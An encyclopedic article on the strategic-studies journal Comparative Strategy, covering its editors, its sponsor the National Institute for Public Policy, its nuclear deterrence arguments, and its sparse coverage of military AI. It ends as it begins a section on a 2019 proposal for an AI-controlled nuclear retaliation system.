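# The journal Comparative Strategy on artificial intelligence, deterrence and strategic stability

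## The journal, its sponsor and the terms of nuclear deterrence

*Comparative Strategy*, first published in 1978, is an academic journal of strategic studies, the field concerned with how states use and threaten military force. Taylor & Francis publishes it, and its sponsor is the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a small think tank in Virginia that argues for strong nuclear forces and missile defense. The journal regularly covers deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the adversary that attacking would fail or do it more harm than good.

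The journal is intended for professional analysts of foreign and defense policy, people in the defense industry, and academics and students of international relations, military science and military history. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Comparative Strategy* page, it publishes commentary by policymakers, texts of US and NATO documents, and testimony before Congress alongside research articles. Researcher.Life, a site that tracks journals, lists papers for June and July 2026 on subjects as varied as naval power in Eurasia, Palestinian propaganda between 1967 and 1970, the defense of the Baltic states, and the conversion of artificial intelligence (AI) into national power.

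### Origins and editors

The first issue, a double one, contained eight articles and a book review, according to the index of the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library. Ray S. Cline, a former senior CIA official, wrote the opening essay, on a new American grand strategy. Four other articles dealt with Northeast Asia, including one on the prospect that more states there would acquire nuclear weapons. The remaining three covered Brazil's nuclear program, South Africa and the Soviet economy. No title mentions the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which is a little surprising given what the journal became known for.

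Richard B. Foster, of the Strategic Studies Center at the research institute SRI International, was probably the journal's founder and first editor. He signed the acknowledgments in that issue and wrote its article on the Soviet economy. The index gives no author for the editor's introduction, "The substance of comparative strategy". According to the Cato Institute's biography of Stanley Kober, a former fellow, Kober worked on Soviet and defense issues at SRI and was the journal's managing editor there, so the journal was at SRI in its early life. Neither document calls Foster the founder or the editor.

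SRI's center was already doing research for the Defense Department's director of research and engineering in 1973, according to the Online Archive of California's *Stanford Research Institute and SRI International reports 1959-1987*. The list also includes studies of Soviet spending and limited strategic war. The journal's closeness to government therefore predates its connection with NIPP.

The first publisher was Crane, Russak of New York, and Ben Russak of that firm wrote a publisher's note for the first issue. The Koninklijke Bibliotheek's *Comparative strategy* record describes a quarterly and lists Taylor & Francis as the later publisher, but does not date the change. The early schedule must have slipped, because volume 20 came out in 2001, when one volume a year would have reached 24. An author's publication list on Military Strategy Magazine's *Editorial Advisory Panel* page places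 a 2019 article in volume 38, which fits one volume a year since 2001.

Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist and co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), was editor-in-chief from 1992 to 2018, according to *Dr. Keith B. Payne*, Missouri State University's profile of him as an emeritus professor. His successor, Steven Lambakis, a specialist in space policy, holds the post today. NIPP does not give the year Lambakis took over, though Payne's departure suggests 2018. Lambakis joined NIPP in 1989. Since 2000 he has supported the director of the Missile Defense Agency, which develops missile defenses for the Pentagon, according to his NIPP biography, *Dr. Steven Lambakis*.

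It is also unclear when NIPP began sponsoring the journal. Payne's appointment in 1992 is the earliest firm evidence of a link, but an editor's employer does not necessarily sponsor the journal. Taylor & Francis has named a different sponsor, the Center for Strategic Studies at the University of Reading in England.

Colin Gray probably connects the two. Gray, a British-born strategist who became a US citizen, founded NIPP with Payne and was its first president. According to NIPP's *In Memory Of Dr. Colin S. Gray* (2020), he moved back to Britain and stayed on as its European director while leading study centers at the universities of Hull and then Reading. Military Strategy Magazine identifies the Reading center as the Centre for Strategic Studies, the body Taylor & Francis named. Gray also sat on the journal's editorial board. These ties make shared or successive sponsorship plausible, but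 neither the publisher nor NIPP explains the discrepancy, and the reference to Reading may simply be out of date.

### The sponsor

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) dates from 1981. Payne and Gray had worked together since the late 1970s, according to *Remembering Colin Gray* (Heuser, Payne and colleagues, 2020). NIPP's *About Us* describes the institute as a non-profit for public education and calls for "drastic rethinking" of the assumptions behind decades of US foreign and defense policy. Its subjects include the spread of missiles, deterrence after the Cold War, arms control, missile defense and space. The journal's statement of aims similarly calls for rethinking the basic assumptions of Western defense planning, and both statements start from the collapse of the Soviet Union.

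The ties to the Defense Department are mainly through individuals. Payne co-chaired the department's Deterrence Concepts Advisory Group in 2001 and 2002, then served until 2003 as deputy assistant secretary of defense for forces policy. For years he also chaired a policy panel that advised US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. If Missouri State University's dates are right, he was editor-in-chief of *Comparative Strategy* throughout.

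In January 2001 the journal's sponsor, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), published *Rationale and Requirements for U.S. Nuclear Forces and Arms Control*, a study of how many nuclear weapons the United States needed and what arms control should allow. That spring the journal printed the study's executive report under the names of Bailey, Barker and colleagues (2001), with Payne among the 28 listed authors. By December the new Bush administration had completed its Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of what US nuclear forces are for. Press reports called the study the "blueprint" for that review, according to NIPP's *From the Archives* (2024).

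Militarist Monitor's hostile profile, *National Institute for Public Policy*, makes the same connection as a criticism. It adds that two of the study's participants, Stephen Hadley and Stephen Cambone, helped oversee the review, while a third, Robert Joseph, took charge of counter-proliferation strategy at the White House. Payne's job at the Pentagon included carrying out the review. Supporters and critics agree that the study mattered. It is less clear how much the journal mattered, because NIPP had already published the text and the study's participants could take their ideas into government in person.

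Accounts of NIPP's funding differ. NIPP says that foundations and private donors, including the Sarah Scaife Foundation and John S. Foster Jr. (not the Foster of SRI), pay for its research and education, and that it accepts no defense industry funding or government contracts for this work or its overhead. Militarist Monitor quotes an earlier NIPP acknowledgment of support from "government, corporate, and private foundation grants and contracts". The two statements may describe different years, so both could be true.

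The tax data in Cause IQ's *National Institute for Public Policy* fit the newer statement fairly well. In the financial year ending November 2023, NIPP took in about $1.9 million, roughly two thirds of it from investment income and asset sales and $587,000 from contributions. It reported no income under program services, where fees for contract work would normally appear. However, Cause IQ still lists on-site support at the Missile Defense Agency among NIPP's programs. NIPP is a small organization with unusually good access. It had eight employees that year and has assets of $21 million, and its spending has fallen by about half since 2007.

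NIPP also publishes the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, a peer-reviewed quarterly that readers easily confuse with *Comparative Strategy*. NIPP publishes it without Taylor & Francis, and it is free online and reached its sixth volume in 2026. The two journals share people, including Payne, who is now one of four contributing editors of the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Editorial Advisory Board* (2026). Articles in the two journals are separate, even when the author and the argument are familiar from both.

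Keith Payne of NIPP could also be confused with Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London and the author of *I, Warbot*. Kenneth Payne writes about how AI will change strategy (King's College London, *Kenneth Payne*).

### Review and reach

The editor of *Comparative Strategy* screens every submission. Research articles then go to at least two independent referees under double-anonymous review, in which authors and referees do not learn each other's names. Authors can pay to make an article free to read; otherwise readers need a subscription.

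The journal's academic audience is modest by the usual measures. Scopus's CiteScore divides the citations a journal's papers receive over four years by the number of papers published in those years. Bridge of Knowledge, a Polish university database, lists the journal's CiteScore as 0.4 for 2011, 0.5 for 2020 and 0.9 for 2023. Researcher.Life lists a CiteScore of 0.7, without a year, and an h-index of 18, meaning that 18 of its papers have at least 18 citations each. The SCImago ranking, which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals, places it in the third quartile of journals in political science and international relations.

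The journal does better on SNIP, which corrects for how often scholars in a field cite one another. Its score of 1.04 is about average. Specialists in defense policy cite sparingly, and officials who read an article rarely cite it. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of the journal's reach among the policy readers it seeks, but they make it unlikely that *Comparative Strategy* sets the academic agenda on any large subject.

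### Deterrence, stability and command

Deterrence can work by persuading an attacker that the attack would fail, as a missile defense may do, or that retaliation would outweigh any gain. A Soviet leader who considered destroying New York, for example, had to expect the loss of Moscow. In extended deterrence, a state promises to use its own forces, including nuclear weapons, to protect an ally, as the United States promised West Germany during the Cold War.

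Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Without it, a threat to retaliate is not credible, because the attack would destroy the weapons needed to carry it out. Submarines are the standard example, since an enemy that destroyed every missile silo and bomber base on land would still face missiles at sea that it could not find.

Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. Counterforce and damage limitation policies both work against this condition. Counterforce means targeting an adversary's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, instead of its cities. Damage limitation means reducing the harm one would suffer in a nuclear war, whether by counterforce strikes, missile defense or civil defense. NIPP's founders took a side in the dispute over whether to preserve mutual vulnerability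 or escape it.

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race to build more weapons. States can have little incentive to do one of these and still have an incentive to do the other.

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to shoot first. For example, suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, every missile carries three warheads, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. An attacker can aim two warheads at each enemy silo by firing 67 missiles. Each silo then has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving, so the victim has about four missiles left and the attacker has 33. Because both governments can work this out, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war.

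If each missile instead carries a single warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 of its missiles to put one warhead on each silo. Striking first therefore disarms the attacker and leaves about 20 enemy missiles. Only the design of the forces has changed; neither state has become more peaceful or trusting.

Arms-race stability concerns what states build when there is no crisis. If one of those two states installed 20 working missile interceptors, the other could no longer count on its 20 surviving missiles and would have a reason to build more. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep missile defenses small in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and many of the treaty's supporters reasoned this way. The United States withdrew in 2002 to deploy defenses against smaller states. According to Payne, in the tribute by Heuser and colleagues, Gray never accepted that arms races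 work mainly by such action and reaction.

Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders knowing what is happening and on their orders reaching the forces. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, networks, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American warning center in Colorado, and the screens falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert.

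A second strike also depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A submarine that cannot receive orders adds nothing to a second strike, so an attacker that doubts it can find the submarines may target the command system instead. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to decide quickly, based on whatever its sensors show in the first minutes.

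## The journal's deterrence arguments since 1978

### Soviet power and strategic culture

Soviet military power, including civil defense, was a main subject of *Comparative Strategy* in its early years. In 1979 Richard Foster wrote about Soviet civil defense, and Francis Hoeber wrote about emergency preparedness in case deterrence failed. Nuclear strategists cared about shelters and evacuation plans because deterrence restrains both sides only if both are vulnerable. If Soviet leaders could protect most of their people and American leaders could not, the United States would have more to lose in a nuclear exchange, and both governments would know it in a crisis.

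The title of Foster's 1980 article, "From assured destruction to assured survival", comes close to summarizing the arguments that followed. Assured destruction was the Pentagon's term in the 1960s for the ability to destroy Soviet society after absorbing an attack. Colin Gray and the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze both wrote in 1980 about SALT, the US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. Keith Payne discussed revising the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1983, and Foster published "The necessity for strategic defenses" in 1987.

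The journal also covered strategic culture, the habits and beliefs about force that a country's leaders inherit from its history. According to Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, Gray essentially introduced the subject in 1981 in another journal, *International Security*. In 1982, *Comparative Strategy* published articles by Rebecca Strode on Soviet strategic style and Edward Boylan on the Chinese cultural style of warfare.

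In *American strategic culture* (1985), Carnes Lord traced American strategic habits to the country's liberal democratic roots and thought some of them too deep for the military reforms then under discussion to change. He also argued that the study of strategy is itself part of a nation's strategic culture and shares its parochialism. An American who assumes that Soviet leaders think like Americans may therefore be parochial, and so may one who is sure that they are indifferent to death.

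### The case against relying on mutual vulnerability

Gray and Payne began with the people the United States was trying to deter. Many American officials and scholars believed nuclear deterrence was close to automatic. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called it "existential". He argued that as long as each side could retaliate with thermonuclear weapons, the terrible uncertainty of using them would deter both, whatever their doctrines.

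Gray replied that this view assumed Soviet leaders weighed costs as Americans did. He saw little sensitivity to human loss in Russian political culture, and he thought that differences in history, goals and political will made it very uncertain what would deter whom, and on which issue. Soviet leaders might find a threat bearable, or not believe it, even if American leaders considered it overwhelming.

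Deterrence can therefore fail even when both sides have a second-strike capability. A leader may misread a warning, care more about the prize than his adversary expects, or believe that he has no choice but to fight. Gray thought this possibility created a duty to plan for failure. He considered the declared US policy of the 1960s and early 1970s, which included a large-scale nuclear strike on Soviet society, immoral and useless for deciding what forces the country needed. He wanted plans to stop further escalation and defenses to save the people who could be saved. He accepted that this might be impossible in many nuclear wars.

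Gray also made an argument based on extended deterrence. He thought Soviet leaders would have little reason to believe the American promise to allies while the American homeland had no protection against retaliation. Even a partial missile defense would help, he argued, because it would reduce the damage the United States risked by keeping the promise and make an attacker less sure of his plans.

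Uncertainty about what deters applies to this remedy too. Soviet leaders might have read American interceptors and shelters as proof of resolve, or as preparation for a first strike. This weakens Gray's claim that defenses strengthen deterrence, but not his humanitarian argument, because saving lives after deterrence fails is worthwhile whatever the adversary thought beforehand.

### What the other side sees

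Critics of damage limitation argue that an adversary that fears losing most of its missiles on the ground and the rest to interceptors can build more weapons or prepare to launch the ones it has before the attack arrives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that state A has 400 warheads. State B strikes first and destroys 80 percent of them. A fires the remaining 80, B's defenses stop half, and 40 arrive.

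Gray and Payne would look first at B's population. Without the strike and the defenses, 400 warheads could have arrived, so B has avoided 360 nuclear explosions. The 40 warheads that get through would still cause an unprecedented catastrophe, but B might survive as a society. Its promise to risk war for an ally is therefore somewhat easier to believe.

A's planners see that only a tenth of their arsenal gets through. If the same percentages hold, they need 800 warheads to land 80 and 4,000 to land 400. A could also land more without building any, by launching all 400 on warning of an attack. B's defenses would stop half, and 200 would arrive, five times as many as if A had waited. But A's leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

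The outcome depends heavily on these percentages, which neither government would know. If the first strike destroyed only 60 percent of A's 400 warheads, 160 would survive and 80 would arrive, so B could never count on being hit by just 40. A would have to worry about anything, including AI, that made its forces easier to find.

The main question is how well 40 warheads deter. If the prospect of losing 40 cities deters B as surely as the prospect of losing 400 targets, A does not need to build more or launch early, and B's expensive preparations have not given it much freedom of action. The argument for damage limitation and the fear of it both depend on someone believing that the difference between these losses matters.

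Russian leaders seem to believe that American missile defense threatens their ability to retaliate. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, attribute Russia's nuclear modernization partly to this long-held conviction. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Its 2024 deterrence policy allows nuclear use if there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, or after an attack on facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

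However, Kristensen and his colleagues also mention parity with the United States, national prestige and weak conventional forces as motives. Gray had argued in the 1970s that such mixed motives drove the arms race, and that American restraint would therefore not end it. Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, took a similar view of the Soviet Union in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". The record supports the critics' claim that defenses provoke a response, but not the stronger claim that a rival would stop building if the United States did.

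### Regional adversaries, then Russia and China again

The case for damage limitation became easier to make after the Soviet collapse, because the likely opponents had smaller arsenals. In the example, a regional power with 10 warheads would have two left after the first strike and would land one. Defenses that could only thin out a Soviet attack might stop most of a small one. American officials also had less experience dealing with the leaders of such states, which strengthened Gray's point about adversaries whose values one does not understand. *Comparative Strategy* printed the nuclear force study during this period, in 2001.

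In 2010 the Obama administration made defending the homeland against limited missile attack its first priority in missile defense. Payne counts this as a sign that both parties' policies had come to reflect Gray's view. They reflected it only in part, since a defense against North Korea is much more modest than one that would let the United States survive a war with Russia.

In *The Second Nuclear Age* (1999), Gray thought it quite possible that world politics would be organized around American and Chinese power within two or three decades, and he expected a resurgent Russia to threaten Ukraine and the Baltic states. Payne has since focused on the same danger. *Deterrence, Extended Deterrence, Arms Control and Allies*, a collection by Payne, Dodge and Rühle (2026), opens with a 2016 article in which Payne warned of a growing risk of war between Russia and NATO. He argued that Moscow used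 the threat of limited nuclear strikes to protect territory it had seized.

Payne contrasted this with a 2012 report in which Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, called a large conflict with Russia implausible. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, his warning looks much more accurate. His example of successful Russian coercion was less accurate. In 2016 he thought that nuclear threats had deterred Sweden from joining NATO and might deter Finland, but both have since joined. In 2024 *Comparative Strategy* published an article by Anna Savolainen on how the two countries gave up non-alignment.

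Elsewhere in that year's volume, Benjamin Kurylo wrote about an emerging military axis between China and Russia, and Asya Gasparyan and Paulo Afonso Brardo Duarte wrote about changes in China's strategic culture. The journal had published its first articles on strategic culture four decades earlier. The Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses lists the volume's full contents in *Current Journal Contents* (2025).

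North Korea gets less attention. Hwee-rhak Park considered how Japan might help South Korea's nuclear deterrence and defense, and Nori Katagiri included North Korea in a study of state-sponsored hackers. Judging by the titles, no article in the 2024 volume is about North Korea's own nuclear strategy. The journal was already covering the country in 1984, when Pak Chae-gyu wrote about its relations with China and the Soviet Union.

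### Counting Russia's warheads

Mark Schneider's "How many nuclear weapons does Russia have?" was the journal's longest nuclear article of 2024. It ran from page 305 to page 433, and the only other pieces in the issue were two book reviews. Schneider is a former Pentagon official and a senior analyst at NIPP, which published a study under the same title in August 2023.

In the NIPP version of *How Many Nuclear Weapons Does Russia Have?*, Schneider (2023) challenges the annual estimates by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that journalists widely cite. The journal had printed similar criticism in 1981, when John Ostrich wrote about methodological problems in the *Military Balance*, the best-known annual survey of the world's armed forces.

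Schneider uses public sources, including treaty declarations, statements by Russian officials, the Russian press and other analysts' estimates. For strategic weapons, he asks how many warheads each type of missile could carry. The Federation of American Scientists listed six warheads for the Bulava submarine missile and four for the land-based Yars, while Russian press reports listed six to ten for each. He also argues that Russia could have secretly loaded more warheads onto its missiles after American inspections stopped in 2020.

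He estimates the possible addition at up to about 2,000 warheads, but some of these depend on a very light warhead that Russia may not have deployed. Without it, he writes, each Bulava or Yars missile could probably carry only six or seven warheads.

Schneider calculates that Russia still has at least 5,000 tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. He bases this on Russia's claim to have cut its Cold War arsenal of these weapons by 75 percent. The calculation requires a starting stockpile of 20,000. If Russia had started with 15,000, 3,750 would remain.

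He writes that Russia might have anywhere from about 6,000 to about 12,000 nuclear weapons. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with his tactical estimate, because 5,000 tactical weapons and the 1,549 deployed strategic warheads that Russia declared in 2022 already add up to more than 6,000.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2024) puts Russia's total for 2024 at 5,580 warheads. Schneider (2024) responded in *The 2024 Edition of the Federation of American Scientists' Report* that this was possible, but that he thought at least twice as many was possible too. The State Department estimated that Russia had 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2024), so Schneider was also disputing the US government's figure for these weapons.

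In March 2026 US Strategic Command published an estimate of its own, which allows a rough check.

| Estimate | Strategic warheads | Tactical warheads | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider, 2023 | No single figure | At least 5,000 | No single figure | About 6,000 to 12,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists, 2024 | 2,822 | 1,558 | 1,200 | 5,580 |
| US Strategic Command, 2026 | 2,600 | Up to 2,000 | Not given | About 4,600 |
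| Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 | 2,606 | 1,794 | 1,020 | 5,420 |

Strategic Command's total is close to the most comparable FAS count, which excludes retired warheads and was 4,380 in 2024 and 4,400 in 2026. Schneider's total includes retired weapons, so 12,000 is not strictly impossible, but Russia would need some 7,400 warheads that Strategic Command did not count. His figure for tactical weapons is at least two and a half times the official maximum.

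Schneider's general answer is that American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet stockpile and could be wrong again. The new estimate is still strong evidence against his higher figures. In 2024 he also cited a press report that Pentagon officials expected Russia to deploy 8,000 warheads by 2026, which has not happened. He expected the Sarmat, a heavy missile, to add at least 1,000 warheads. It was due to enter service in 2023, but its test in May 2026 was its first known success since April 2022.

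Schneider was right on one smaller point, his objection that he could see no reason for the FAS to lower its tactical estimate from 1,816 in 2023 to 1,558 in 2024. After Strategic Command published its figure, Kristensen and his colleagues raised the estimate to 1,794. They say they do not have high confidence in this number, and that their estimates of deployed strategic warheads will become less reliable now that New START, the last treaty limiting those forces, has expired.

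The dispute is also about motives. Schneider suggests that low counts serve the FAS's interest in arms control, and notes that Hans Kristensen, its main author on the subject, co-wrote a 2009 proposal to cut the US arsenal to 500 weapons. Kristensen and his colleagues warn that the US military tends to favor worst-case estimates. High counts could equally be said to suit NIPP's case for stronger nuclear forces. Schneider's use of Russian sources is a more serious problem. He distrusts Russia's assurances that it observes treaty limits, but relies heavily on its state media for how many warheads its missiles can carry, which Russia has good reason to boast about.

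### Is the position hawkish?

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, in effect calls Payne hawkish in Arms Control Wonk's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2012). He reduces Payne's nuclear policy to "more, please" and says that Payne was willing to call a war with 20 million American dead a win. Lewis was presumably thinking of "Victory Is Possible", which Gray and Payne published in *Foreign Policy* in 1980.

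Lewis's main evidence is a contradiction in Payne's arguments. In 2012 Payne criticized the Global Zero report for treating security as mainly a state of mind, and insisted that physical threats matter. Three years earlier he had defended nuclear weapons on psychological grounds, arguing that they could deter enemies and reassure allies even if they had little use in war. Both positions can be true, since real weapons cause real fear. Lewis's stronger point is that a person who uses whichever argument favors keeping the weapons will never find evidence that there are too many.

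Lewis thinks a small force that can survive an attack and hit a few valuable targets provides whatever deterrence is available. He asks what Payne would do with a 301st warhead if a few hundred will not deter Russia.

Payne's (2026) lecture at the US Air Force Academy, *Critical Strategic Deterrence Questions for Today*, offers an answer, although it does not mention Lewis. Payne distinguishes "easy" deterrence, which threatens a limited number of centers of an enemy's society, from "difficult" deterrence, which threatens defended military and political targets and avoids deliberately targeting society. American policy began moving toward difficult deterrence in the early 1970s under both parties, largely to make promises to allies more believable. In his account, Warhead 301 is for a military target, and there are more such targets now that the United States has both Russia and China to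 deter.

This answer is coherent and in one respect more humane than Lewis's. It also partly justifies the phrase "more, please", because under it the United States needs more warheads whenever an adversary builds another silo or base.

Payne told the cadets that nobody should call a weapon "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" without detailed knowledge of the opponent and the situation, and that missile defense is probably stabilizing in some cases and destabilizing in others. He still favors missile defense and points to its recent performance in the Middle East. That performance is weaker evidence for defense against a nuclear attack, because a city can survive one missile in ten getting through if the warheads are conventional, but may not if they are nuclear.

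Lewis and Payne also disagree about allies. Lewis argues that the United States protects them mainly with conventional forces, and that doubts about its nuclear promises are political and hard to resolve with different weapons. Payne replies that Japan, South Korea, Poland and Germany now openly discuss nuclear options of their own, partly because they think the United States has too few nuclear weapons suited to regional war. Yet in the preface to his 2026 collection, he also blames Washington's blunt complaints about its allies and an apparent erosion of its commitments. Those causes are political, as Lewis would expect, and more warheads would not remove them.

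Payne's views on nuclear forces, missile defense and arms control can reasonably be called hawkish, but the word is misleading if it suggests that he or Gray wanted a nuclear war or expected to win one with few losses. According to Payne, Gray doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited, and an editor put the word "victory" in the title of one of his articles without his knowledge. Scott Sagan, a Stanford scholar of nuclear weapons, wrote in 1983 that few people would dispute the need to plan for the failure of deterrence.

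The word fits the journal as a whole less well. Only three of the 32 research articles in the 2024 volume have titles about nuclear weapons or missile defense, though they take up about a quarter of the pages. Two of the three each filled a whole issue apart from book reviews. Schneider of NIPP wrote one, and the journal's editor, Steven Lambakis, wrote the other, on space sensors.

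## What the journal has published on military AI

*Comparative Strategy* has published little on military AI. At least three articles since 2022 are about AI or autonomous weapons: one on defeating AI weapons, one on the ethics of killer drones, and one on turning AI into national power. None appears to be about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A few other articles cover satellites, missile warning and hacking, which affect nuclear stability with or without AI.

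This list is probably incomplete. It is based on the contents of eleven consecutive issues, from the second of 2023 to the last of 2024, and on scattered records for 2022 and 2026. It could be missing articles from 2017 to 2022 or from 2025, as well as early articles about computers in command from the 1980s.

### Autonomous weapons

The article most directly about AI opened the first issue of 2022. In *AI weapon systems in future war operations; strategy, operations and tactics*, Ploumis (2022) thinks it quite probable that autonomous weapons will replace human will and action at every level of war, from national strategy to single battles. He writes that such weapons are already in use and can deal with threats faster than people can. He argues that defeating them will take "unconventional cognition".

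The reasoning is plausible. Someone who can't react as fast as a machine has to do something the machine handles badly. Suppose an automated air defense has learned to recognize attacks from recordings of earlier raids. A pilot who flies the usual route slightly faster gains almost nothing, but decoys unlike anything in the recordings might get through. But the trick may only work once, because the defender can add it to the recordings. AI systems have also become much better since 2022 at finding moves that people had not considered, so unconventional thinking is a less secure human advantage than it was then.

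Ploumis treats AI as a military advantage, in this case one that an enemy has and an army must overcome. His abstract does not mention nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and his advice could even work against stability. Surprise is useful in battle, but in a crisis between nuclear-armed states, one side's unusual move may look to the other like the start of a first strike, especially if the other side relies on software trained on past behavior to interpret it.

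In 2023 he wrote for the journal again, on Napoleon's strategy and grand tactics as a model for the twenty-first century. The same issue included Andrew Brown's article on whether emerging technologies will revolutionize terrorism, according to *JW Q3 2023 Combined* (2023), a quarterly list of journal contents from H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians.

Brown's second article that year was "Ethics, autonomy, and killer drones: Can machines do right?", which H-Diplo's *Journal Watch, First Quarter 2024* (2024) lists first in the final issue of 2023. Whether a machine can act ethically is a different question from whether it makes nuclear war more likely, because a drone that never harmed a civilian could still be destabilizing if it could find and destroy missile launchers. The same issue had an article by Stephen Cimbala on nuclear stability among three nuclear superpowers, but its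 title mentions no new technology.

The article on converting AI into national power appeared in summer 2026. Judging by its title, it also treats AI mainly as an advantage to be won.

### Sensors and warning

The articles on sensors relate more directly to the nuclear balance. Igor Moric's "Nuclear stability in a world with overhead transparency" appeared in the fifth issue of 2023, according to H-Diplo's *Journal Watch, Fourth Quarter 2023* (2023). Overhead transparency means that satellites can see much of what happens on the ground. This matters for second-strike capability because Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on trucks, which are safe in the open only while the enemy does not know where they are.

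Satellites help an attacker more when they pass more often. A launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour can be up to 40 kilometers away one hour after a satellite photographs it, which leaves an area of about 5,000 square kilometers to search. If the next satellite passes after five minutes, the launcher has moved at most 3.3 kilometers, and the search area is about 35 square kilometers, 144 times smaller. In practice, launchers keep mostly to roads, which makes them easier to find, but clouds, tunnels and decoys make them harder to find.

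No government could employ enough people to examine pictures of a whole country every five minutes. Software that recognizes launchers in images would therefore be important to any attempt to threaten a second strike this way. An article on such threats is relevant to military AI even if AI is not in the title.

"Space sensors and missile defense", by the journal's editor, Steven Lambakis, ran to 57 pages in the first issue of 2024.

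Much of the case for putting such sensors in space is that the curve of the Earth hides low objects from radars on the ground. Without hills or the bending of radar waves in the air, a ground radar could see a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometers from about 3,700 kilometers away. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies through the upper atmosphere at an altitude of perhaps 50 kilometers, would come into view only at about 800 kilometers. At three kilometers a second, it would cover that distance in about four and a half minutes. Satellites could follow it for much longer.

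Better tracking can make a crisis safer by giving leaders more time to find out whether a warning is real. It can also make interceptors more effective, which risks an arms race. AI could help with both by distinguishing real launches from false alarms and warheads from decoys. Payne's caution about calling weapons stabilizing or destabilizing applies to tracking sensors.

In April 2026 the journal published an article on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance capabilities on or around the Moon, according to Researcher.Life. The Moon is a poor place to watch for missile launchers because it is about 384,000 kilometers away, and the smallest detail a telescope can make out grows in proportion to distance. A telescope that could distinguish objects 30 centimeters apart from an orbit 500 kilometers up would need them to be about 230 meters apart if it were on the Moon. Lunar sensors would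 be more useful for watching spacecraft far from Earth. They probably matter to nuclear warning mainly because they could help protect the satellites that detect launches.

### What the 2023 and 2024 issues contain

The 2024 volume has 32 research articles, none with AI in the title. Three are about cyber operations or cyber threats, all in the third issue, according to the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses. Divy Raghuvanshi and Sourabh Kumar wrote about cyber and quantum threats to space systems, and Thangjam Singh and a co-author wrote about India's cyberpower strategy. Nori Katagiri's study of state-sponsored hackers in China, Iran, Russia and North Korea covers 2003 to 2021.

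Hacking is one way to attack a nuclear command system. A government that finds an intruder in its warning network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to shut the network down before an attack.

The only item on military robots in the 2024 volume is C. Dale Walton's review of the book *Warfare in the robotics age*. The review is about a page long and immediately follows Schneider's 129 pages on Russian warheads.

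The five issues from 2023 contain 29 research articles. Of the 61 articles in all eleven issues, including those 29, only Brown's on killer drones has a title about autonomous machines.

An article can discuss AI without mentioning it in the title. Lambakis and Moric could both have discussed AI at length, as could Ilai Saltzman in his 2023 article on technological competition and Amos Fox in his 2024 article on proxy forces and "transparent battlefields". A title can also suggest AI content that the article lacks. The "electoral technologies" in the title of a 2023 article about Ukraine and Kazakhstan are probably campaign methods rather than machines.

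The 61 titles include too little on AI to identify an editorial line on it. Even nuclear weapons and missile defense together account for only six. Others are about the Taliban insurgency, Australian special forces in Borneo, the Panama Canal and the reform of Liberia's army. Most authors appear to come from outside the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP).

The sponsor's interests are clearer in the special issues. Lambakis, Schneider and a team led by Payne each filled an issue apart from the book reviews, and their three articles take up more than a fifth of the pages in these eleven issues. Payne's team, which included Matthew Costlow and David Trachtenberg, wrote about deterring China in the Taiwan Strait. H-Diplo notes that they adapted the study from a 2022 issue of NIPP's *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, so the two journals sometimes share material.

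In the issues they filled themselves, analysts at the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) wrote about Taiwan, missile defense and Russian warheads. This fits NIPP's statement of aims for the journal, which attributes the changing strategic landscape to Russia, China and hostile regional powers and does not mention technology. But the journal covers many subjects, and its editors would probably accept a good article on AI in nuclear command. The shortage of such articles may have more to do with specialists on the subject, who have mostly published elsewhere.

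## The debate over AI in nuclear command, 2019 to 2026

### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, suggested in the online defense magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need an AI system that could order nuclear retaliation. McGiffin sits on the advisory board of NIPP's other journal, the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*.

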